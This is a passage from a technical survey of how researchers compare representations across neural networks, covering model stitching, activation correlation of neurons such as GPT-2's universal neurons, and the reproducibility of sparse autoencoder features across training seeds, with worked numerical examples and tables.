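| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
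| Direct matching, distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Random guessing | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

Any useful measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself, but task loss matching often didn't. Direct matching always did, and its high accuracy coincided with activations in the receiver's normal range. But between transformers trained from different seeds, the accuracy score from direct matching identified the right layer barely more often than guessing. CKA did better in both comparisons across seeds.

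Balogh and Jelasity also repeated the tests that Ding and colleagues used to compare similarity scores with probe accuracy. The accuracy score from direct matching had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 across two kinds of test, three datasets and two architectures. CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes each did much worse in at least one setting. However, the probes predicted the same classes that the networks were trained to predict, so the results show little about other features.

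Regression can also be too strict or too lenient. It weights directions by variance, so even a small remaining error may lie in a direction that later layers depend on. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found that matching one layer of the vision models SigLIP and DINOv2 still left a relatively large difference in their final features. Earlier, when Lenc and Vedaldi trained maps to undo image flips, the maps that most closely reproduced the activations of deeper layers did not give the best classification.

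### Testing what each network ignores

Direct matching does not reliably detect when two networks use different cues. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, stitched a network that relied on coloured pixels that encoded the class into an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. In the deeper layers, both direct matching and task loss matching indicated high similarity. This is probably because both networks group images by class at that depth, so the regression can map one set of clusters onto the other.

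Their remedy also tests whether the two networks ignore the same differences between inputs. It has four steps:

1. Take a training image x and record the sender's activations at the layer of interest.
2. Start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels, in 200 small steps, until the sender's activations are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
3. Train T on such images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target. The target can be its activations at the join, its activations in later layers or its output probabilities.
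4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images, and compare its output probabilities with the receiver's.

Suppose the sender responds only to colour and the receiver only to shape. If x is a red 0, x′ can be a red image of no particular shape, since the sender treats the two alike. The receiver does not classify x′ as a 0, so T learns a map that fails on real digits. If both networks ignore the same things, the receiver responds to x′ as it does to x, and T learns the right map. The method requires training targets from the receiver. It does not work with the correct labels, because the label of x′ is the same regardless of how the receiver responds to the image.

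Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four kinds of sender into the same CIFAR-10 receiver: the receiver itself, a network from another seed, a self-supervised network and the network that relied on coloured pixels. The more the sender differed from the receiver, the more sharply similarity fell, and for the pixel-based network it quickly dropped to chance.

In another experiment, they added pixels that encoded the class and were absent from both networks' training data. Every standard method used these pixels to improve the score. The new method largely prevented this, although in transformers T still used the pixels somewhat when its target was the receiver's output probabilities.

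Two networks that respond similarly to real photographs could still get a low score from this method, because the images x′ start as noise and may look nothing like photographs, and the networks may respond to them differently. This difference may matter for an audit of unusual inputs, but less for one of everyday use. Athanasiadis and colleagues found higher similarity between networks trained to resist adversarial changes to images than between ordinary ones, which suggests that ordinary networks differ considerably in what they ignore.

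The method can also fail to match a network with itself, as it did for a large vision transformer when the targets were output probabilities. All the experiments used image classifiers. Extending the method to language models would require another way of finding x′, because text consists of discrete tokens that cannot be adjusted gradually like pixels.

### Stitching as usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, take a different approach. They keep ordinary stitching but state more precisely what it measures. Usable information is the information about a target that a predictor of limited power can extract from a representation. For a given family of stitching maps, they show that the information about the labels that the receiver's layer adds to the sender's is

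max(0, loss of the best stitched network − loss of the receiver),

where the loss is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label. If the receiver's loss is 0.20 and the best stitched network's is 0.35, the receiver's layer adds 0.15. If the result is zero, the sender's layer provides everything about the labels that the receiver's remaining layers can use.

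Successfully stitching one representation into another network doesn't show that the reverse would work. For example, a layer's output is a function of its input, so the layer itself maps input to output perfectly, but if it has discarded information, there may be no map from output back to input. Almudévar and Ortega therefore divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiving network's own accuracy in each direction and report the smaller ratio. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 vision models, the two directions often gave quite different results.

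Testing both directions does not solve the problem that Smith and colleagues found, since their colour and digit networks could be stitched both ways. In the usable-information account, this result is correct. When colour and shape always occur together, they carry the same information about the label, and both networks represent that information. Successful stitching does not show that the networks have any other information about the images in common.

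The account also suggests that using a more detailed task makes the test stricter. Under certain conditions on the family of maps, two layers that are equivalent for a detailed task are also equivalent for any coarser task derived from it, but the reverse need not hold. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input. Almudévar and Ortega tested this relationship between detailed and coarser tasks on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups, and found that similarity was consistently higher for the groups than for the classes.

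For the coloured digits, a finer task would vary colour and shape independently and require the stitched network to predict both. A sender that had discarded the shape would fail, but one that preserved the shape without using it would still pass. Even this test therefore shows only what a layer contains, not whether the network uses it.

### Interpreting successes and failures

A successful stitch shows that the sender's layer contains enough information for the map T and the receiver's later layers to solve the tested task. If the task has few classes, the layer needs little more than separable clusters. Success does not show that individual features match, because T can mix all the units of a layer. It also does not show that the receiver would normally use the information in the same way.

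A failed task-loss stitch is stronger evidence of a difference, but only if training would have found a good map had one existed. A stitch can fail because the sender lacks the information, because it encodes the information in a form that an affine map cannot translate, or because training missed a good map. When Smith and colleagues stitched random clusters into one VGG19 network, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on T's starting values. In another experiment, they added a strong penalty on T's weights, and accuracy when stitching from a colour network into a digit network fell to 9.7% at the last position. Stitching the colour network to itself under the same penalty gave 10.3%, so the failure could not show whether the two networks differed.

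Several controls help to rule out other explanations:

| Control | What it tests | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stitch the receiver to itself | Whether training can find a map known to exist | Low accuracy |
| Use an untrained sender | Whether the task requires a trained sender at all | Accuracy close to the trained sender's |
| Use one random cluster per class | Whether separable classes are enough | High accuracy |
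| Shuffle the inputs within each class before direct matching | Whether the match extends beyond class membership | Little change in the score |

The untrained sender is an especially important control on easy tasks. In the test with coloured rectangles and a greyscale digit receiver, Smith and colleagues found that an untrained sender also reached 100%. Colour passes easily through random filters, so the trained sender's success was not evidence of what it had learned.

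Shuffling inputs across classes destroys class information as well as the pairing of individual images, so almost any real relationship between the networks will pass that control. Shuffling within classes is a more demanding test. Smith and colleagues did something similar with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They joined an encoder for pictures of clothing to a decoder for handwritten digits, paired each type of clothing with a digit, and matched the images within each pair at random. The stitched network still produced recognisable but blurry digits. Because the images were matched at random, this result could not have depended on any correspondence between individual images.

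Language models may be a harder test, because predicting the next token requires many more distinctions than sorting images into ten classes. When these distinctions outnumber the units in a layer, the linear algebra above does not guarantee a solution. Researchers already use affine maps to transfer SAEs between language models, but the stitching experiments described here all used vision models.

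Even on a detailed task, a low average penalty can hide the loss of a rare feature, as can a high neighbour overlap. Checking whether a stitched network has preserved such a feature requires testing it on inputs where the feature determines the answer.

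## Correlating the activations of single neurons and features

CKA, neighbour overlap and stitching each score a whole layer, so they cannot show that individual features match. Activation correlation tests this more directly. Researchers run the same inputs through two networks and look for pairs of units, one from each, that are active on the same inputs.

### From a table of correlations to a best match

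For unit i of the first network and unit j of the second, the Pearson correlation over N tokens is

ρᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₜ (vᵢ(t) − μᵢ)(v′ⱼ(t) − μ′ⱼ) / (σᵢσ′ⱼ),

where vᵢ(t) is the unit's activation on token t, μᵢ is its mean and σᵢ its standard deviation. The best match of unit i is the unit j with the highest ρᵢⱼ.

Unlike CKA, a unit's best-match correlation depends on the choice of axes. If a layer has two independent units with equal variance, rotating its activations by 45 degrees leaves the CKA between the original and rotated layers at 1, but no unit in one layer then has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other. The only changes that always preserve the best-match correlations are reordering the units and rescaling or shifting each one.

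The method goes back to *Convergent Learning* (2015), in which Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different seeds. In the first layer, the correlation between a unit and its best match in another network ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had almost exact counterparts and others had none. The researchers also paired the units one-to-one, which worked for units with close matches, but the others often correlated much less with their assigned partners than with their best matches. They suggested that one network might use six units for faces where another uses five, which would leave one unit without a counterpart.

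### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). At each of two sizes, they compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, using 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset. Storing all the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running sums and calculated every correlation from those at the end.

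A high best match does not by itself show that the second network has a corresponding neuron, since a random mixture of its neurons might match just as well. To measure this, they multiplied the activations of each layer in the second network by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer, and searched the resulting mixtures for a best match. The excess correlation of neuron i is

ϱᵢ = average over the other models of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ),

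where ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation with mixture j. A neuron with an average best match of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.25 has an excess of 0.60. If the baseline were 0.45, the excess would be only 0.40.

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close match in one seed usually had close matches in the other seeds too, typically at a similar depth.

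These low percentages show only that the networks seldom represent the same feature with a single neuron. The networks could still share many features. If both spread a feature over many neurons, no single neuron need have a high excess correlation.

### What these neurons do

Universal neurons were active less often than other neurons in the same layer, but sometimes very strongly, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. To find out what they respond to, Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automated tests, each of which measured how much of a neuron's variance a label such as "contains a digit" explained. Most of the neurons they identified fell into a few families:

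- **Single tokens.** The most common type responds to one word or word fragment and occurs mainly in the first two layers. A subgroup responds to individual letters and, more weakly, to tokens that start with them. It covers 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet.
- **Previous token and position.** Some neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma. Others depend only on how far into the text the model has read.
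- **Grammar.** These neurons respond to negation, plurals or particular verb forms.
- **Topics.** Examples include medical text, text in languages other than English, and places in Canada or Japan.

A neuron's activations show when it responds, and its output weights show which next tokens it makes more or less likely. Prediction neurons, which raise the probability of a related set of tokens such as years, became increasingly common in the second half of the network. In the last layers, suppression neurons, which lower the probability of such a set, outnumbered them. This pattern was nearly the same in all five seeds of GPT-2 medium. It is evidence that the models are organised similarly, although it does not match individual neurons between them.

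Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on neurons in GPT-2 medium and found two that affect how certain the model is about the next token. The first, in the last layer, had large output weights but almost no direct effect on the scores of individual tokens. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalisation step shrank the differences between the scores, which made the model less certain but barely changed the rank of the correct token. The second neuron, with nearly opposite output weights, made the model more certain. They cautioned that the real mechanism may be more complicated, because raising the first neuron's activation sometimes had the reverse effect.

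Other neurons can switch off an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens. They direct its attention to the first token of the text, from which it typically copies very little. When the team removed one such neuron's contribution, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

These experiments show what particular neurons do within one network. They did not test whether intervening on a neuron and on its match in another seed changes the two models' outputs in the same way, which is needed to show that matched neurons have the same function.

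### When shared neurons appear

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using the same threshold but only 5 million tokens. Most of the matching appeared early. The share of neurons that were universal was 4.74% a quarter of the way through training, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three quarters. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, with the highest rates in the last layers.

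Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. The effect was largest in the first layer. Removing non-universal neurons had little effect, and they concluded that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

The comparison is hard to interpret. They describe the control as removing all non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total, and it would be surprising if a model could lose that many with little damage. If the control removed fewer neurons, the comparison depends on how many. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights, so removing them could do more damage even if their universality made no difference.

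### Do larger models share more neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether the share of universal neurons falls as models grow. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that the share does fall in language models of up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match. They set no minimum correlation, so their percentages are not comparable with those above.

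In one test, they compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seed:

| Model | Neurons | Shared, before training | Shared, after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to the power 0.68. Doubling the total therefore gives about 60% more shared neurons, but the fraction that are shared falls by about a fifth. Across different model families, the exponents were between about 0.5 and 0.7.

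Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of superposition in which features compete for neurons of their own. The r-th most important feature has an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β > 1. The network can separate features from one another only by a total amount proportional to its number of neurons, N, and separating a feature further brings diminishing returns. The best allocation gives feature r a separation of (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank r₀, and none beyond it. The total separation grows as r₀^β, so the cutoff grows as N^(1/β). Features well inside the cutoff each dominate a neuron in every network, while the rest are mixed together differently in each one.

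An exponent of 0.68 corresponds to a β of about 1.5, but every exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β, so the scaling alone is a weak test of the model. The model also predicts that shared neurons should become more selective as networks grow, while the others do not. Approximate measures of selectivity supported this prediction in language and vision models.

### From neurons to SAE features

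Because of superposition, comparing neurons can miss features that networks share. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) shows this in small networks that differed only in their seed. The networks had learned many of the same features, but almost no neuron had a match with a correlation above 0.5, because each network had distributed the features over its neurons differently. In the two larger of three network sizes, SAE features matched better than neurons.

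Bricken and colleagues made the same comparison in language models. They trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, trained an SAE with 4,096 features on each, and matched every feature in the first SAE to the most correlated feature in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the neurons of the two transformers. Features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with their matches, and a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had a correlation of 0.85. No neuron in the first transformer came close to representing Hebrew or base64; the best correlations were 0.10 and 0.18.

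The median of 0.46 for neurons is compatible with the finding that only 1% to 5% of neurons are universal, because Bricken and colleagues did not subtract a rotated baseline and a median is different from the share above a strict threshold. They also excluded 460 features, or 11% of the first dictionary, that were active on fewer than one token in a million or on none. The median for features therefore doesn't cover the rarest ones.

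Correlating activations is also the usual first step in comparing SAE dictionaries from different networks. Lan and colleagues used it to pair features before comparing their geometry. If two dictionaries were trained on the same network, researchers can compare the decoder vectors directly, since both dictionaries use the same coordinates.

### What a correlation means for sparse features

SAE features are zero on most tokens, which makes their correlations easier to interpret. Suppose two features are either on or off. They fire on n₁ and n₂ of N tokens, and on n₁₂ of these together. If both are rare, the product of their means is negligible and

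ρ ≈ n₁₂ / √(n₁n₂).

With a million tokens, this gives:

| First feature fires on | Second feature fires on | Both fire on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

The second and third rows have the same score but describe different situations. In the second row, each feature fires on half of the other's tokens. In the third, the first feature fires only where the second does, on a quarter of its tokens. This happens when one SAE learns a single feature for base64 text and the other learns separate features for its letters and digits. If four such features divided the 4,000 tokens equally, each would score about 0.50 against the broader feature, although their sum would match it perfectly. Reporting n₁₂/n₁ and n₁₂/n₂ separately distinguishes the two cases, because both ratios are 0.50 in the second row,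 while in the third they are 1.00 and 0.25.

Real features also vary in strength. Suppose two features fire on exactly the same tokens, but their strengths on those tokens are independent, each with mean m and standard deviation s. For rare features, the correlation is about m²/(m² + s²), which is 0.50 when m and s are equal. A correlation of 0.50 can therefore also come from two features that always fire together.

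In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) saw signs of this when they matched SAE features between Pythia-160M and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. Features whose matches scored close to 1 were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two matched features responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. A threshold such as 0.9 would therefore mainly select simple features.

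A few strong activations can produce a high correlation between features that mostly fire on different tokens. Suppose two features each fire at strength 1 on 1,000 tokens and at strength 100 on ten others. If they share only those ten, their correlation is 0.99.

### Why best matches can mislead

Choosing the best of many candidates biases the score upwards. If we compare a feature that fires on ten tokens in a million with 25,000 unrelated features that are equally rare, each of those has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a token with it. At least one usually will, with a correlation of about 0.10. A large sample makes this effect negligible for features that fire often, but tokens from the same document are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of tokens. Choosing each partner on one set of documents and calculating the correlation on another removes the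 bias.

Shuffling the tokens of one network shows how many matches would arise by chance. When Dravid and colleagues did this, only about 20 to 100 mutual best matches remained between two models. The rotated baseline instead keeps the tokens aligned and tests whether the second network's own neurons match better than random mixtures of those neurons.

As with neighbour overlap, neither baseline removes matches that arise only because both networks were given the same text. Bricken and colleagues scrambled the weights of a trained transformer and trained an SAE on its activations. Many of the SAE's features still responded to single tokens, including "file" and "nature", and most of the others had no clear interpretation. High correlations between single-token features are therefore weak evidence of shared learning. Dravid and colleagues found few matches between the neurons of untrained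 networks, so this problem may be worse for SAE features than for neurons, because an SAE can extract token identity from a random layer. A fair comparison needs a control in which SAEs are trained on the activations of untrained networks.

Correlation also requires activations from both networks on the same pieces of text. Networks from different families often use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits a word into "un", "believ" and "able" and another splits it into "unbeliev" and "able", a neuron in the first network has three activations for the word and a neuron in the second has two. Dravid and colleagues cut the text only where both tokenizers have a boundary and average the activations within each piece. Averaging the first network's activations on "un" and "believ" lowers the value for any feature that fires on only one of them.

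Ordinary text contains few examples of rare behaviour, which is a more serious problem for safety. A feature that fires once per million tokens appears about 100 times in Gurnee and colleagues' sample, but only about five times in Nandan and colleagues' sample. Networks may also agree less on rare material. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of models trained from different seeds converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens than for infrequent ones.

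Two neurons can be highly correlated but differ in rare behaviour. Suppose both fire on the same 10,000 tokens of computer code. The first also fires on 100 tokens of threats, and the second on 100 tokens of recipes. Their correlation is 0.99, but a monitor for threats that works with the first neuron would fail with the second. Gurnee and colleagues considered a similar explanation for the many universal neurons that seemed to duplicate others in the same model. These neurons might respond to the same common features but to different rare ones. Finding such differences requires calculating the correlation only on text that contains enough of the rare behaviour.

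### Equal firing without equal effect

Two features that fire together may still do different things. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that suppress years fire most often when the next token is a year. A neuron that promotes years and one that suppresses them may therefore respond to similar text.

In a one-layer transformer, a feature's direct effect on the output is easy to estimate from its logit weights, which are the amounts by which it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Bricken and colleagues compared these weights for their matched features and found widespread disagreement. The two Arabic features had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. Another pair, which responded to abbreviations of the journal name *PLOS ONE* in citations, had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between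 logit weights.

Most of this disagreement may be harmless. Both *PLOS ONE* features strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation. They differed in their small effects on thousands of other tokens, most of which were too unlikely to come next for the difference to matter. Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied each feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. Pairs of features with similar activations usually had similar values on this combined measure, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that activation correlation was a good proxy for both kinds of similarity in their one-layer models.

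This conclusion is less secure for other models. The combined measure includes the activations, so it agrees with activation correlation partly by construction. In a deeper network, a feature also affects the output through later layers, and logit weights do not capture that effect. A direct test would remove each feature of a matched pair from its own network and compare how the predictions change on each token. Bricken and colleagues considered doing this for every feature but judged that it would take too much compute. Testing only the few features that a safety monitor relies on would take much less.

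## Matching SAE features when the network is the same

When a feature from one network's SAE has no match in another network's SAE, the second network may lack the feature, or its SAE may have failed to find it. Training two SAEs on the same network shows how often the SAEs cause mismatches, because there is no difference between networks to cause them. The same-network match rate is the share of one SAE's features that the second SAE also finds. Researchers have reported rates of both 42% and 94%. A match rate of 40% between two different networks is almost as high as the method allows if the same-network rate is 42%, but suggests a large difference between the networks if it is 94%.

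The match rate between networks is comparable to the same-network reference rate only if both use the same matching rule, dictionary size and amount of training. Researchers usually have to match features between networks by correlating their activations, and in that case the reference rate should come from activations too.

### From cosines to a match rate

Within one network, the usual measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors,

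cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) = dᵢ · d′ⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖d′ⱼ‖),

which is 1 if both features add the same direction and 0 if their directions are at right angles. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the comparison starts from a table of all the cosines. Here is an invented one for two SAEs, A and B, with four features each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
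| A2 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| A4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The simplest rule matches each feature in A to its nearest feature in B. Two features in A can then share a match, as A2 and A3 do with B2. Mutual nearest neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's nearest, which excludes A3 because B2 is closer to A2.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. It pairs A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a combined 1.57. Giving A2 its favourite, B2, would leave A3 with B3 and a combined 1.20. Finally, a threshold decides which pairs count as matches:

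| Rule | Threshold 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match, from A to B | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Best match, from B to A | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Hungarian assignment | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It runs the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature fires. A feature counts as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. If the encoder vectors in the example paired A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, only A1 could still count, and the rate at 0.7 would drop from 75% to 25%.

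On real dictionaries, best matches and Hungarian assignment give nearly the same results. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share with either. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules selected nearly identical sets of features, with an overlap of 0.978. Best matches also take much less time and memory to compute. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and Belrose's work, reported that one Hungarian assignment for dictionaries of 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

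Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report the average absolute cosine of the Hungarian pairs instead of the share of features that match. An average of 0.80 could come from every pair having a cosine of 0.80, so it does not mean that 80% of features match. Taking absolute values also counts opposite decoder vectors as a match, even though they change the layer's activations in opposite directions, because SAE activations are never negative.

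### What a cosine of 0.7 means

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. Only 49% (0.7²) of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so two "shared" features can differ in about half of what they add to the layer. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excludes more than 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder matchings differ.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also arrived at a threshold of 0.7, using a different method. They added features from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Features whose highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction. Features above 0.7 tended to make the reconstruction worse, since the smaller SAE already had something similar. The same test gave a threshold of 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma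 2 2B, so a fixed threshold need not mean the same thing in different models.

Another check is whether matched features have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model describe the features in each matched pair and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

Random directions are very unlikely to produce matches above 0.7. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given vector has a cosine of only about 0.14. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports this kind of baseline by matching two random dictionaries of the same size.

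Starting both SAEs from the same dictionary is a more serious source of false agreement. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), two SAE runs with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between features with the same index. For more than 99.5% of features, the best match in the other dictionary had the same index. The features would be ordered differently if the runs had started from independent random dictionaries, so the two runs almost certainly started from the same one.

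Two SAE training runs must start independently for their match rate to measure what training finds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why another team could match features so well between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case, "archetypal" dictionaries, whose fixed initialisation makes two runs identical before training begins.

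### From 94% to 30%

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of features had a match above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights, but they shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

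Several settings help explain the gap. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. They used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest feature activations on each input and set the rest to zero. Raising k lowered the overlap. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the type Leask and colleagues used, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Leask and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries and did not require the encoder vectors to match.

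Some of the features without a match were interpretable. One Pythia feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model predicted with 86.5% accuracy whether the feature was active on a text. The feature assigned to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. A single SAE can therefore miss features whose activity can be described and predicted.

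Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a universal list of the features a network uses. They attribute this to the SAE training problem, which has many local optima, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions of similar quality.

Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If each feature independently had a 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some features are evidently much harder to reproduce than others, which an average match rate does not show.

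### Which features come back

To measure the difference feature by feature, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, on the same data in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, which is the same-network match rate under the best-match rule. This rate is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the network, layer and dictionary size differ and the best-match rule doesn't use the encoder.

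About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Another 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fell in between.

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. The automatic descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4%, compared with 32% for stable features.

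To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features rarely fire. Even so, removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the prediction loss only modestly. Removing stable features worsened both far more.

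Because these are averages over ordinary text, they do not show that one can ignore any particular unstable feature.

In each SAE, the decoder vectors of the unstable features were concentrated in fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable features, about 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions compared with 80%. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also accounted for the unstable features of an SAE trained with a different seed nearly as well as that SAE's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues concluded that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different axes within the same region.

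A synthetic example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, shows how this can happen. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features outside the plane almost perfectly from every seed. Each SAE also found the plane but divided it into different directions, so the features in it reappeared only about 25% of the time. With 20 directions crowded into two dimensions, many other sets of directions can reconstruct the data about equally well.

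The evidence for this mechanism is weaker in GPT-2. The layer has 768 dimensions, so a region covering about 60% of them has more than 450. Two SAEs can agree on a region that large but agree on very little inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may contribute.

Training 96 SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim and Dasari, 2026) reports that six statistics from a single TopK run predict stability well. The best predictor was how crowded a feature's surroundings are, and features in dense parts of the dictionary were more likely to reappear. Part of this effect may come from the matching, because a region that is crowded in one dictionary is probably crowded in the next, which makes a close match easier to find.

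### Stability depends on the SAE type

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE types on the same GPT-2 layer. JumpReLU SAEs set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
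| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable, but it explained the least variance. The JumpReLU SAE matched the best TopK SAE's explained variance with a third as many unstable features, so differences in reconstruction don't fully explain differences in stability.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs reached an average matched cosine of 0.80 across seeds, higher than ReLU SAEs. They had tuned each type to maximise this score, so the results compare the two types at their best. Their ReLU SAEs also contained many features that hardly ever fired, which lowered the average. Neither ranking is likely to hold for every model and setting, and a reference rate from one type of SAE is a poor guide to the rate for another.

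The training objective also affects how consistent the features are across seeds. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs trained only to preserve the network's output learned different features with each seed, while those trained to reconstruct the layer's activations were stable.

### Good reconstruction comes before stable features

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features fell early in training but then levelled off at about 8%, even when training continued to 10 billion tokens.

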